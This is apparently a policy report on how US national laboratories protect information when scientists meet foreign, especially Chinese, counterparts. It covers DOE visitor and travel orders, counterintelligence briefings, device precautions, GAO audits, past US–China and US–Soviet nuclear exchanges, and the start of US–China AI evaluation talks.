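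Under the policy, scientists know before they start whether their work is classified, and if it isn't, they can talk about it. But the policy had critics from the beginning. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that universities had been relieved too soon, because the directive and its covering memorandum left the administration a loophole. The exception for statutes is wide, since Congress can always pass more of them.

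### Do "sensitive" categories erode the directive?

Some of the three groups of sensitive subjects fit the directive better than others. Export controls rest on statutes, and the Commerce Department's rules largely exclude fundamental research. The vulnerability category also rests on statute, through federal information security law, and a list of flaws in government computers is rarely fundamental research.

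The Risk Matrix is harder to reconcile with Reagan's directive, because it covers research that classification and export rules do not restrict, the kind the directive was meant to leave open. Order 142.3C lists the directive among its references but does not explain how the two fit together.

The best defence of the matrix is that it does not stop anyone from publishing. It only affects which foreign nationals may have access at the department's laboratories. Classification would be far more restrictive, since scientists could then neither publish the work nor share it with most foreign colleagues. But the directive protects the conduct of research as well as its reporting, and conducting research includes choosing colleagues. A 2024 law requires the department to assess the counterintelligence risk that visitors pose, but it does not clearly permit the department to restrict whole subjects.

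The order exempts published information, but not on sensitive subjects. Read literally, it would require a Berkeley scientist to get approval before explaining a published paper to Lin if the matrix restricted the paper's subject, even though Lin could download the paper in Beijing. The department's guidance on the previous order suggests that it would not insist on approval, but a cautious scientist might still decline to talk to Lin.

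The directive remains in force. The Defense Department has reaffirmed its commitment to it, according to a September 2025 update from COGR, an association of research universities. In January 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, announced new measures to protect the fundamental research it funds from foreign influence and theft (*The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). These measures are compatible with that commitment if they only screen people and funding. But Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* warns university lawyers that the government may be narrowing the protection for projects or collaborators it considers risky.

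The critics are right about the matrix, because scientists cannot rely on an exemption for open research if a separate list can restrict the same research. Their case against the vulnerability category is weaker. A working method for breaking into computers can do harm whether or not a scientist intends to publish it, so a meeting on AI testing would need to keep it out even if the directive had no exceptions.

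## How are the American participants and their devices protected?

Limits on topics don't help much if American scientists don't notice someone trying to get around them. Energy Department counterintelligence officers therefore brief scientists before some meetings and debrief them afterwards, and scientists must report certain contacts. Laboratories can also limit what scientists keep on their laptops and phones, in case someone copies the data.

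### Who gets a briefing

The duty to report contacts comes from the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Program* (2004), an order that still appears to be in force. A revised order on intelligence work from the Department of Energy (2026), issued in February, cancelled only a 1992 order on foreign intelligence, and Order 142.3C lists the 2004 order among its references. Fermilab's contract still included the 2004 order after the changes of August 2026, but this is weaker evidence because a cancelled order stays in a contract until someone removes it.

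The Department of Energy's newer travel order, *Official Travel* (2026), replaced three older ones on 5 August. Local instructions may not reflect it yet. Berkeley Lab told staff in *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) that 34 of the directives changed that summer were in its contract, and that updating its policies to match would take weeks or months.

The 2026 travel order gives counterintelligence officers more discretion. The Department of Energy's *Official Foreign Travel* (2000) required them to brief and debrief every employee who went to a sensitive country, meaning one on the department's list for extra review. The new order provides for "appropriate" sessions as the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence sees fit, so it would allow a scientist to return from China without a debriefing.

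| American participant | Who briefs and debriefs |
|---|---|
| Host, sponsor or escort of Lin, the Beijing statistician, at Berkeley | Counterintelligence officers, under Order 142.3C |
| Speaker at the Berkeley workshop who hosts nobody | Order 142.3C does not name speakers; officers may still choose to brief them |
| Traveller to Shanghai | Counterintelligence officers, at their discretion, whether or not the traveller has a security clearance |
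| Traveller who meets Lin in Geneva | The same as for Shanghai |

The travel order thus covers the Geneva meeting, which Order 142.3C does not. At Berkeley, the speaker is the least protected, because Lin will put her questions to the speaker, who probably knows more about the subject than the escort does. An organiser can fix this by asking the officers to brief everyone on the American side.

Discretion lets officers spend their time on the riskiest trips. But they have to choose before they know what happened, and a trip that looks routine may turn out to matter.

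### What officers tell people before a meeting

Two old fact sheets, written under Department of Energy orders that have since been replaced, show what a pre-briefing can contain. According to one, *Counterintelligence Support to Hosting Foreign Visitors*, a host learns how the visitor's country targets people, what the counterintelligence office knows about earlier related visits, and which technologies at the site the country's intelligence services want. A host could not easily find out about those earlier visits on their own.

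Hosts are also advised to compare each visitor's identification with the original request and to refuse last-minute additions or substitutions to a delegation, because the indices check won't have covered the new people. If a delegation might split up, hosts should have enough escorts for each group, and the escorts need to know what they are protecting.

The fact sheet warns about visitors who wander off and take offence when someone stops them. A collector may cause an awkward scene on purpose, because a host trying to smooth things over may become too helpful. Honest visitors also get lost and take offence, and the sheet says that most visitors come only to collaborate. Hosts can avoid much of the awkwardness by explaining the rules when visitors arrive.

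The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Support to Foreign Travel* warns travellers about hidden microphones and cameras in hotel rooms, restaurants and cars, and about eavesdroppers at social events. It also warns of "bag operations," in which someone steals, photographs or copies papers or a laptop left unattended. Travellers should not leave sensitive material in a hotel room, even in the safe.

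### What scientists must report

The 2004 order requires federal employees to tell their counterintelligence office about:

- official or private travel to a sensitive country, and travel anywhere to discuss sensitive subjects
- substantive professional, business or personal relationships with nationals of sensitive countries
- substantial foreign funding for a trip to any country
- anyone, of any nationality, who seeks unauthorised access to sensitive or classified information

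Site managers must also tell employees to report suspicious requests. The order's examples include requests for documents unrelated to the meeting, requests to carry a parcel or letter home and post it in the United States, and any request that makes the traveller uncomfortable. An officer would probably ask about all of these in a debriefing.

The order is unclear about which contacts participants must report. It defines a substantive relationship as one that lasts, usually for months or years, and involves sharing private information or forming emotional bonds. Three days of talking to Lin about statistics would not qualify. But the order's examples of contacts to report also include "professional contacts and relationships with sensitive country foreign nationals," which, read literally, covers every conversation with a Chinese scientist at a conference. An earlier Department of Energy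 memo had already restated the rules from scratch to end confusion about them.

A scientist who is unsure whether to report a contact will probably report it, since doing so is little trouble. If everyone does this, however, officers have to search for the few important reports among hundreds of routine ones.

### What happens to a report

Counterintelligence officers enter the results of debriefings into their databases. The Department of Energy keeps separate classified databases on contacts with foreigners at its sites. With these databases, an analyst can see, for example, that three scientists who have never met were all asked the same question.

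The office shares what it learns with affected research programmes and security staff, and uses the reports to improve later briefings. If a report suggests that someone has disclosed classified information to a foreign power, the local officer must forward it immediately, and headquarters refers it to the FBI under a 1995 law.

Since September 2025, the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence has also run the department's insider threat programme, which looks for employees who might betray or harm it. Combining counterintelligence with this programme makes sense, since both depend on noticing small signs. But a scientist who admits to having said too much at dinner is now telling the office that decides whether employees are a threat.

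### Clean laptops and phones

The 2026 travel order's list of duties for federal travellers covers matters such as passports, visas and travel charge cards, but not laptops or phones. The old fact sheet for travellers requires that unclassified computers hold no sensitive, classified or proprietary information and that the laboratory inspect them before they come back on site. FBI advice to business travellers goes further and recommends a clean laptop, a clean phone and a new email account where possible.

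A loaned device that has never held sensitive files is safer than an everyday laptop from which they have been deleted. Deleted files are often recoverable, and saved passwords stay on the machine.

| Stage | What happens | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Technicians install a fresh system and add only the slides, published papers and travel documents | A thief gets almost nothing that the audience will not see |
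| Accounts | The traveller uses a temporary email account, with no saved passwords and no route into the laboratory's internal network | A stolen password opens one nearly empty account |
| During the trip | The traveller keeps the device at hand, turns it off when not using it, and plugs in nobody else's drives or chargers | Someone copies the device or installs software on it |
| Return | Technicians collect the device before it joins any laboratory network, then inspect and wipe it; the traveller changes every password used abroad | The device brings hostile software home |

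The laboratory's export officer should check the list of files before the trip. A nearly empty device also helps at the border, because if an official demands the password, the traveller can hand it over without exposing much data.

The inspection cannot prove that a device is safe. Some hostile software is stored in the chips that start the computer, where it can survive a wipe, so a laboratory that expects a determined attacker may prefer to use cheap machines only once. The traveller's own phone is a more common problem, because a scientist who brings it along with a clean laptop still brings years of messages, photographs and contacts to the meeting.

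### Visitors' devices and the meeting room

When the visitors come to the United States, the laboratory has to consider their devices, because a phone can take pictures, record sound and transmit. The old guidance for hosts bars cameras and note-taking where a visitor could learn something just by looking, and it requires hosts to tell visitors about limits on using computers and copiers.

Choosing a suitable room is usually easier than confiscating phones. If the workshop is in a conference room with nothing sensitive in sight or earshot, visitors can keep their phones and take notes as usual. Organisers can then limit the phone ban to tours of the laboratory.

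Visitors can use a guest network that is not connected to the laboratory's own systems. The laboratory can also collect the visitors' slides in advance and show them from a dedicated computer, so that nobody has to plug an unknown drive into a staff machine.

The Department of Energy's *Foreign Interaction*, a set of headquarters procedures last revised in 2019, requires escorts to be US citizens with permanent department badges and to stay with the visitor throughout. Visitors always need an escort in security areas and outside working hours. Escorts can stop visitors from photographing a whiteboard, but visitors can still remember what was written on it.

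### Remote meetings and exchanged files

A video call avoids the risks of hotel rooms and border crossings, but it is easy to record, and the Americans cannot see who else is in the room at the other end. It is safest to assume that the other side is recording. The host can enforce the rule against last-minute additions by admitting only people on an agreed list. Speakers should share a single document instead of their whole screen, because everyone on the call would see any message that popped up during a talk.

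The briefing rules also cover video calls unevenly. The travel order applies to trips. Under Order 142.3C, a call about unpublished work can require a host, whom officers then brief. If the call falls under the order's exemption for published work, the Americans may get no briefing, even though Lin can ask the same follow-up questions in either call.

Both receiving and sending files carry risks. The old fact sheet for hosts lists fraudulent use of data exchange agreements as a technique of foreign intelligence services. An outgoing document can contain deleted text, comments, or the names of people who edited it, and a spreadsheet can include rows the sender meant to leave out. Before sending a file, the Americans can export it to a plain format, have a colleague check it, and keep an exact copy of what they send.

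Incoming software needs more care. Suppose Lin offers a program that runs her statistical tests automatically. An American who installs it on an office computer gives unknown code access to everything that computer can reach. The American can instead run it on an isolated machine that holds no other data, has no network connection and can be wiped afterwards. Saved AI models need the same treatment, because files in some common formats can run code when opened. If the Americans send software in return, its source code may need an export licence.

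Often the delegations don't need to exchange programs. If Lin describes her method well enough for the Americans to write their own version, they avoid the security problem and check whether the description is complete.

### Three days in Shanghai

Suppose Ellen Marsh is a statistician at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only national laboratory run by federal employees. Lin invites her to a workshop on published statistical methods for testing AI models, to be held in Shanghai from 10 to 12 March 2027. Marsh plans to leave on Monday 8 March.

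In January, Marsh's laboratory checks the topic against the Risk Matrix because China is a country of risk. If the matrix restricted the topic, an under secretary or a delegate would have to grant an exemption before she could start a travel request. Published statistics are unlikely to be restricted. She also tells her counterintelligence office about the invitation. In older guidance, one Department of Energy office asked for 45 days' notice, which would mean telling it by 22 January.

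**By 5 February**, Marsh enters the trip in the Foreign Travel Management System, the department's travel database. The order requires this at least 30 days before departure, a deadline that falls on a Saturday. She attaches the agenda and her slides. The database notifies the counterintelligence, security and nonproliferation offices, so they learn of the trip even if she forgot to call them.

To travel to China on official business, Marsh needs clearance from the US embassy, an official passport and a Chinese visa, which can take up to 30 days, according to the Department of Energy's *General Travel Guide*. A headquarters official responsible for the programme, or a delegate, gives final approval. If she worked for a contractor, as most laboratory scientists do, her laboratory would approve the trip, headquarters would have five business days to object, and she would not normally need an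 official passport.

In late February, Lin's institute proposes an extra day at a partner laboratory in Hangzhou. Under the order, changing an itinerary in a country of risk requires new approval, as does adding an agenda topic that the matrix restricts. Marsh declines the extra day. She can politely cite the rule as her reason, and can do so again if someone repeats the invitation once she is in Shanghai.

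In the week before the meeting, a counterintelligence officer briefs the American participant, and they agree on what she will say if someone asks about colleagues or unpublished tests. She also collects a loaned laptop and phone, and leaves her own phone at home.

In Shanghai, Marsh gives her talk from the slides her laboratory has already reviewed. At dinner on the second evening, a man who was not on the participant list asks which of her colleagues work on military projects. She says she doesn't follow other people's work and asks him about his own. Later he asks her to take a small gift home and post it to a former student in Pittsburgh, and she declines. She writes nothing about him on the laptop, because anyone who read it would learn that she was suspicious.

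**After 13 March.** On the flight home, Marsh writes down the name of the man at dinner and what he asked. She hands in the laptop without connecting it to anything. In the debriefing, the officer asks who attended, what people wanted to know, whether anyone asked about colleagues, and whether she ever lost sight of the laptop. She mentions the man, and also that two people asked how many staff her group has. That question seems trivial to her, but the officer may already have heard about it from someone else.

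If her programme office wants a trip report, she writes it separately and leaves out classified information. The trip record should be closed within 60 days of her return, by 12 May.

### Where the protection fails

Marsh's trip went well partly because the man at dinner was clumsy. A skilled collector would have asked about staffing while chatting about how hard it is to hire statisticians, and she might have enjoyed the conversation and forgotten it. People can't report an approach they never noticed. Taking notes helps, but notes written in Shanghai can be stolen, and waiting a day to write them makes them less complete.

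A scientist who let something slip may not report it candidly, out of embarrassment or fear of losing a clearance or future travel. The office's responsibility for insider threats makes that fear more reasonable. Officers could reduce it by promising that an honest mistake, reported promptly, will not by itself count against anyone. They cannot extend the promise to disclosures of classified information, which the law requires them to refer to the FBI.

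Debriefing each member of a delegation separately and comparing the accounts would also help, because one person may remember a question that another has forgotten. An officer who debriefs only the delegation's leader will hear mostly about the leader's conversations.

A clean laptop protects only files and accounts at home, which a thief could otherwise copy in minutes. It doesn't protect what Marsh knows, and at a technical meeting the other side mainly wants to talk to her. If the laboratory has money for only one precaution before a three-day meeting, an hour's briefing is probably more useful than the laptop. The laptop would be the better choice for a scientist whose everyday computer holds export-controlled data.

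### Do the duties fall unequally on scientists of Chinese descent?

Suppose Grace Chen, an American citizen born in Shanghai, works with Marsh and attends the same workshop. Her mother still lives in the city. The two women follow identical rules, but Chen has far more to report. Her relationships with relatives and old classmates count as substantive under the 2004 order because they are long-lasting and personal. She has to notify the counterintelligence office whenever she visits her mother, even on holiday.

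People with a security clearance have more to report. *What You Need to Report if You Have a Government Clearance*, from UCOR, the contractor cleaning up the department's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, includes an immediate relative's move to a sensitive country. Order 142.3C also limits non-citizens, so a colleague with a green card who was born in China may not host Lin, although Chen may.

Complaints that scientists come under suspicion because of their ancestry date back at least to the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos. The laboratory dismissed him in 1999 during an investigation into Chinese espionage. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. The judge apologised to him. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence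 at Los Alamos, said that Lee's ethnicity had been a major reason for the investigation. Energy Department officials denied this, but Energy Secretary Bill Richardson set up a task force on racial profiling.

Similar complaints followed the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in 2018 and prosecuted several academics of Chinese descent for failing to disclose ties to China. Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's national security division, ended it in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. His finding concerned prosecutions, not complaints that some people have to fill in more reports than others.

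The best defence of the reporting rules is that they depend on whom employees know and where they travel, not on ancestry. An American of any background with a close friend in Beijing would have to report the friendship. Family ties can also matter to security, because a government can pressure relatives within its reach. In February 2026, the Department of Energy required its intelligence office to appoint a civil liberties and privacy officer.

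This defence justifies asking Chen about her mother, but not treating her answers with more suspicion than Marsh's. We can't tell from the written rules whether officers do that. Figures on how often officers open an inquiry after similar reports from employees of different backgrounds would be better evidence. Without them, some scientists in Chen's position will probably travel less or report less, and officers will hear less from some of the people best able to notice something odd in a conversation in Shanghai.

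## How well have such protocols worked?

GAO repeatedly found in the 1980s and 1990s that the Energy Department's weapons laboratories were not controlling foreign visitors properly. Yet the espionage inquiries the government had published by late 1999 did not name foreign visitors as the source of lost secrets. The controls may have mattered less than officials supposed, or losses may have gone unnoticed or stayed classified.

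### The 1997 audit

GAO examined records of visits to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia from January 1994 to December 1996. People from the 25 countries the Department of Energy then considered sensitive made 5,472 of the visits. The list included Israel, India and Taiwan as well as Russia and China. The department obtained 892 indices checks on these visitors, about one for every six visits.

| Laboratory | Visits from sensitive countries | Checks | Share | Visits from China | Checks | Share |
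|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 1,602 | 700 | 44% | 474 | 185 | 39% |
| Los Alamos | 2,714 | 139 | 5% | 746 | 12 | 2% |
| Sandia | 1,156 | 53 | 5% | 244 | 2 | 1% |
| All three | 5,472 | 892 | 16% | 1,464 | 199 | 14% |

Livermore's figure is somewhat too low, because some of its visitors had a recent check on file and did not need another.

About 4% of the checks turned up derogatory information, such as a suspected tie to a foreign intelligence service. GAO also found that 13 people with suspected intelligence connections had entered without a check, eight at Los Alamos and five at Sandia. Sandia had approved another eight but had no record of whether they came. GAO could not confirm that any of these visits had harmed US security.

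The true number was probably higher than 13. If the 4,580 unchecked visits had been like the checked ones, about 180 would have produced derogatory information. This is only a rough guide to the true number, because officials did not choose at random whom to check, and derogatory information does not prove that someone is a spy.

GAO also looked at what the visitors came to discuss. Besides the 72 visits that the laboratories had identified as sensitive, it reviewed 167 others and found many on subjects that were on the department's own list or close to it:

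- A Russian visit to Los Alamos concerned ways of detecting secret nuclear tests.
- An Indian citizen from a defence-related facility worked at Los Alamos on compounds of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons.
- A British citizen at Livermore worked on three-dimensional simulations of implosions, which are important for modelling nuclear tests.

The department's export-control officials could not tell from the paperwork whether anyone had disclosed sensitive information. They said the laboratories should have referred these visits to them for review.

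### Weak rules and broken rules

Many of the missing checks were not required, because Los Alamos and Sandia began using a partial exception from the department in August 1994. They had to request checks only for visitors who would enter a security area or discuss a sensitive subject. The department was trying to reduce costs and backlogs as visits increased quickly. GAO's *DOE Security* (1996) reported an average of nearly 6,000 visits a year between January 1993 and June 1996, 55% more than in 1986 and 1987.

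The exception was also weak because it relied on hosts to decide whether a subject was sensitive. They used criteria that laboratory managers called broad and outdated, and the staff who processed their requests lacked the technical knowledge to question the hosts' decisions. When a host considered a subject harmless, the department did not review the topic, and the visitor was usually not checked. Livermore and Sandia began to correct this in 1996 by having a specialist read the requests. Livermore's reviewer found some visits of concern and acted to keep sensitive subjects out of them.

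In the 1980s, the Department of Energy often failed to carry out the background checks its own rules required. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1988) examined 181 visitors from communist countries, 176 of whom required checks. The department obtained no data on 119 of those 176 and completed only six checks before the visit. The 1994 exception then allowed two laboratories to leave most visitors unchecked.

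Other failures in the 1997 audit came from people ignoring rules they knew:

- One employee hosted visitors from sensitive countries on ten occasions without the required approval.
- Another met foreign visitors off site without approval, after an official had told him that he risked a reprimand but not his security clearance.
- A third, told to limit the hours of foreign researchers who were helping him, moved them and the research to a place outside the laboratory.

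Employees had also disclosed classified information to foreign visitors in unclassified workshops and conferences. GAO described these disclosures as inadvertent. Stricter vetting would not have prevented them, because the American employees could have made the same mistakes with visitors who had passed every check.

The laboratories also had few people to enforce the rules. In 1996, Los Alamos had the equivalent of 1.1 counterintelligence staff for nearly 1,000 visitors from sensitive countries, and Livermore had 5.5 for about 550. The department's own security surveys still rated all three visitor programmes satisfactory, because they mainly assessed how the programmes were organised and managed and did not test whether sensitive unclassified information was safe.

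A year later, little had changed. GAO told Congress in *Department of Energy* (1998) that the controls "remain ineffective" almost ten years after its first report. The following April, *Key Factors Underlying Security Problems at DOE Facilities* (1999) described 20 years of repeated weaknesses in the department's security.

The department has since closed the biggest gaps in its rules, because a host may no longer avoid an indices check on someone from a country of risk by calling the subject harmless. But GAO's figures from the 1990s do not show how well the laboratories follow the present order.

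### What auditors can count

Auditors can count missed checks and recorded breaches, but not the thefts that a protocol prevented or the ones nobody noticed. There is no record when a questionnaire deters an intelligence collector from coming, or when a scientist remembers a briefing and changes the subject. A laboratory with few recorded incidents may therefore have good controls or poor detection.

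The same problem affects GAO's count of espionage attempts against travelling staff. If briefings improved, travellers would probably recognise and report more attempts, so the record would look worse.

Auditors also cannot see much of the evidence. For the 1997 audit, the CIA refused GAO access to its data on visitors' backgrounds, and the FBI would not provide information about possible espionage at the laboratories. GAO could verify some visitors' intelligence connections through other counterintelligence officials, but it could not match a missing background check with a particular loss.

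The closest available comparison is between Livermore, which had not asked for the exception, and Los Alamos and Sandia, which had. All 13 documented cases were at Los Alamos and Sandia, which suggests that the exception let in people whom officials would have wanted to know about. The comparison does not show that Livermore lost less information. GAO counted only people who had entered without a check, so a laboratory that checked more visitors would normally have fewer such cases.

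The Energy Department thought GAO overstated the value of the checks, because foreign intelligence services increasingly used "non-official collectors" whose records were clean. GAO replied that the checks were only one factor in approving a visit. The 4% figure supports GAO in that the checks did find people worth watching. But nobody knows how many collectors passed, so the department could be right that the checks missed the most capable ones.

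### Contacts with China's weapons scientists

American and Chinese nuclear scientists had been visiting each other since the 1970s. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes many of these visits from experience in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. The main go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had ties to China's weapons programme.

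In 1982, Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Agnew walked through the tunnels, picked up some rock cores and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. In June 1988, Yang brought five scientists from the Chinese weapons programme to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. Five Americans went to Lop Nur two years later. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that three of them worked in foreign intelligence analysis.

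According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the Americans saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, and what they learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. Facts that seemed harmless individually became useful when the Americans combined them.

China did not get equal access. In February 1994, Yang brought another delegation, including a general, to the three American weapons laboratories. The visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the 1990 visit to Lop Nur, and the Energy Department refused.

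That July, Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up a formal programme. Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, sets out its rules in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998).

- The subjects were nuclear arms control and nonproliferation. Officials could add others case by case.
- Scientists took part unofficially, and no government officials joined the exchanges.
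- A group chaired by the State Department, with members from the Defense Department, the National Security Council and other agencies, gave policy guidance and reviewed the results.
- Both sides contributed, and the United States sent no money to China.

The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. After a series of workshops to choose topics, the two sides began comparing computer models of how material spreads in the atmosphere, which can help detect nuclear tests. At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, American scientists explained how their laboratories help the government control nuclear exports. Eighteen of the Chinese participants travelled 28 hours to attend. The US embassy considered the workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

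The largest project was a demonstration of technology for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, planned for July 1998 near Beijing. The Chinese side was to provide the room, the material and the measuring instruments, while the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and software. China could use the result to protect its own material, and neither side had to discuss weapon designs.

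The Chinese institutes also set limits. In 1996, the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mining, which would make it easier to tell a mine blast from a nuclear test. China's Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had analysed the country's nuclear tests, declined because it feared the data would let others work out the yields (explosive power) of past tests. The fear was sensible, given what the Americans were learning about the tunnels.

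It is hard to say how much the exchanges improved China's nuclear security. Hecker found lax or nonexistent safety and security practices at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing in 1994, and saw them change dramatically over some 40 visits to China. But he attributes the change partly to China's work with the IAEA.

### The Cox Committee and its critics

In June 1998, Congress set up a committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox to investigate launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets, and in October it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories, according to CISAC's *The Cox Committee Report*. On 25 May 1999, the committee reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88 used on submarine-launched Trident II missiles (Congressional Research Service's *China*). It also recommended that the inspectors general of five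 agencies examine the security risks of scientific exchange programmes, according to the Arms Control Association.

The committee thus asked whether China had stolen warhead secrets and whether the laboratory exchanges were a route for theft, two questions that the public debate could easily treat as one. The formal programme's workshops began only in fiscal 1996, so they could not have been the source of anything China obtained in the 1980s. The older, less formal contacts could in principle have been a source.

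Marco Di Capua, an arms control specialist at Livermore, answered the second charge in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*. He wrote that the committee had suggested contacts were uncontrolled, but that "elaborate controls were in place at the very beginning" and stayed in place. Prindle's account of the oversight group, written a year before the committee reported, supports his claim that controls existed, though it cannot show that every scientist followed them in conversation.

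The physicist Panofsky objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had alleged extensive losses without weighing them against the benefits of cooperation. Both critics had a stake in the matter. Di Capua worked in the field that the exchanges served, and Panofsky had built close ties with Chinese physicists when he ran the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. But Panofsky's objection is sound regardless, because even an accurate list of losses cannot show whether a programme was worth its risks.

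The government suspended the exchanges after the committee's allegations. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that resuming them was still a sensitive subject fifteen years later. Some cooperation continued through civilian channels. A Sandia paper, *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (2011), describes work to secure nuclear and radiological material under an agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

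The programme was suspended without public proof that its controls had failed. Good controls may prevent leaks, but they protect a programme from suspicion only if its managers can show outsiders what the scientists exchanged.

### The restrictions of 1999

In June 1999, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" and urged Congress to create a more independent agency to oversee nuclear weapons. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration, which began work in March 2000.

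Congress also imposed the 1999 moratorium on visitors from sensitive countries and required background reviews of such visitors by law. The department could therefore no longer exempt a laboratory from the reviews by changing its own order, as it had in 1994.

The moratorium stopped a whole class of visits for about a year. Even with a full list of espionage cases before and after, nobody could say how much of any change was due to it, because Congress and the department changed a lot else at the same time. The department had rewritten its visitor order in July 1999, tightened its guidance on unclassified subjects, and proposed wider use of polygraph tests. One year is also a short time in which to detect spying.

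### What the restrictions cost

As these measures took shape, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, assembled a committee to examine them. The committee had access only to the unclassified parts of the espionage reports. It published its findings in *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999).

The committee started from the amount of contact at stake. In 1998, the three laboratories received 6,398 foreign visitors, about 1,824 of them from sensitive countries, and their own staff made 5,799 official trips abroad. It expected severe restrictions on this contact to do several kinds of damage:

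- The Energy Department's laboratories do only 1 to 2% of the world's research and development, so they depend on work done elsewhere, including for the computer models that replaced nuclear testing.
- The best scientists would not want to work "behind the fence." About 52% of doctoral students in American science and engineering programmes were not US citizens, many of them from China and India.
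- A country that the United States kept out of its laboratories would keep Americans out of its own, which would make arms reductions harder to verify.
- The laboratories could not help Russia to secure its weapons-grade material without meeting Russian scientists.

These are reasoned predictions, and the committee published them too early to measure the moratorium's effects. It did have evidence of one drawback, since it understood that indices checks had recently taken far longer than the ten days the department was aiming for.

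The committee saw no sign of significant recent losses of classified information through foreign visitors or staff travelling abroad. It concluded that the existing procedures had been generally adequate but needed another look. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with GAO's findings, because GAO had just described the same procedures as ineffective.

GAO and the committee differed partly because GAO asked whether the department had followed sound procedures, while the committee asked whether secrets had got out. Some inadvertent disclosures in workshops might not count as a "significant" loss. But GAO had also heard in confidence about recent cases of possible theft or compromise of sensitive information in which foreign nationals at the laboratories played a prominent part. The details of those cases are classified, and the committee as a whole had not seen the classified assessments.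 The committee's confidence about visitors therefore deserves less weight than its account of the drawbacks of restrictions.

The committee advised the department to build "high fences around narrow areas." This meant strictly protecting classified information and using the government's existing export controls for the rest, without creating new categories of sensitive unclassified work. The department has since created such categories with its Risk Matrix. The committee's warning still applies, since staff who must guard a long list of subjects may pay less attention to the few that matter most.

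### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union managed a much more sensitive exchange, in which each measured one of the other's nuclear explosions. They had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests, but had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to check compliance. In December 1987, they agreed to try out their methods side by side.

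Small delegations first visited the test sites in January 1988. Neither side let the other move freely around its site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Complete Historic Visit to U.S. Nuclear Site*. The visitors got a full schedule and practical information about housing and transport. Afterwards, the two delegations said in a joint statement that they had the information they needed to start designing the experiment. The hosts could keep visitors to a small part of the site because everyone knew exactly what the visitors had come to do.

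The Americans wanted to measure the yield with a method called CORRTEX. The Los Angeles Times' *May Set Precedent on Verification* explained that they would lower a cable into a hole about 30 feet from the one holding the explosive and measure the cable's electrical signals during the blast. They could calculate the yield from how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviet side thought seismic instruments, like those used for earthquakes, were good enough.

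Each team brought its own equipment to the other's site, so neither had to trust the other's instruments, but each had to let a rival place instruments very close to a nuclear device. In July, the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Soviet hosts also let the Americans drill the hole with their own rig.

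The tests took place in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured the yields and were to discuss the results together. On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and did not intrude on the host's secrets (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House had pressed for the method from the start, so its judgment was not independent. Better evidence is that the two governments then used the comparison to agree on verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

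The experiment was easier to control than most scientific exchanges. It concerned only yield, which each government had agreed beforehand to let the other measure. Both sides were equally exposed, and both governments had approved the plan at a high level. China had no such agreement with the United States when its scientists turned down the seismic study in 1996, and yield was what they wanted to keep secret.

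## What would American and Chinese AI evaluators tell each other?

American and Chinese AI evaluators would start with a much vaguer task than the nuclear scientists of 1988, who knew exactly what they had come to measure. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Best practices could mean a glossary or a set of secret test questions about hacking.

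### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The talks began with President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). Beijing then confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI. Both worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The two sides did not trust each other much. A White House memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

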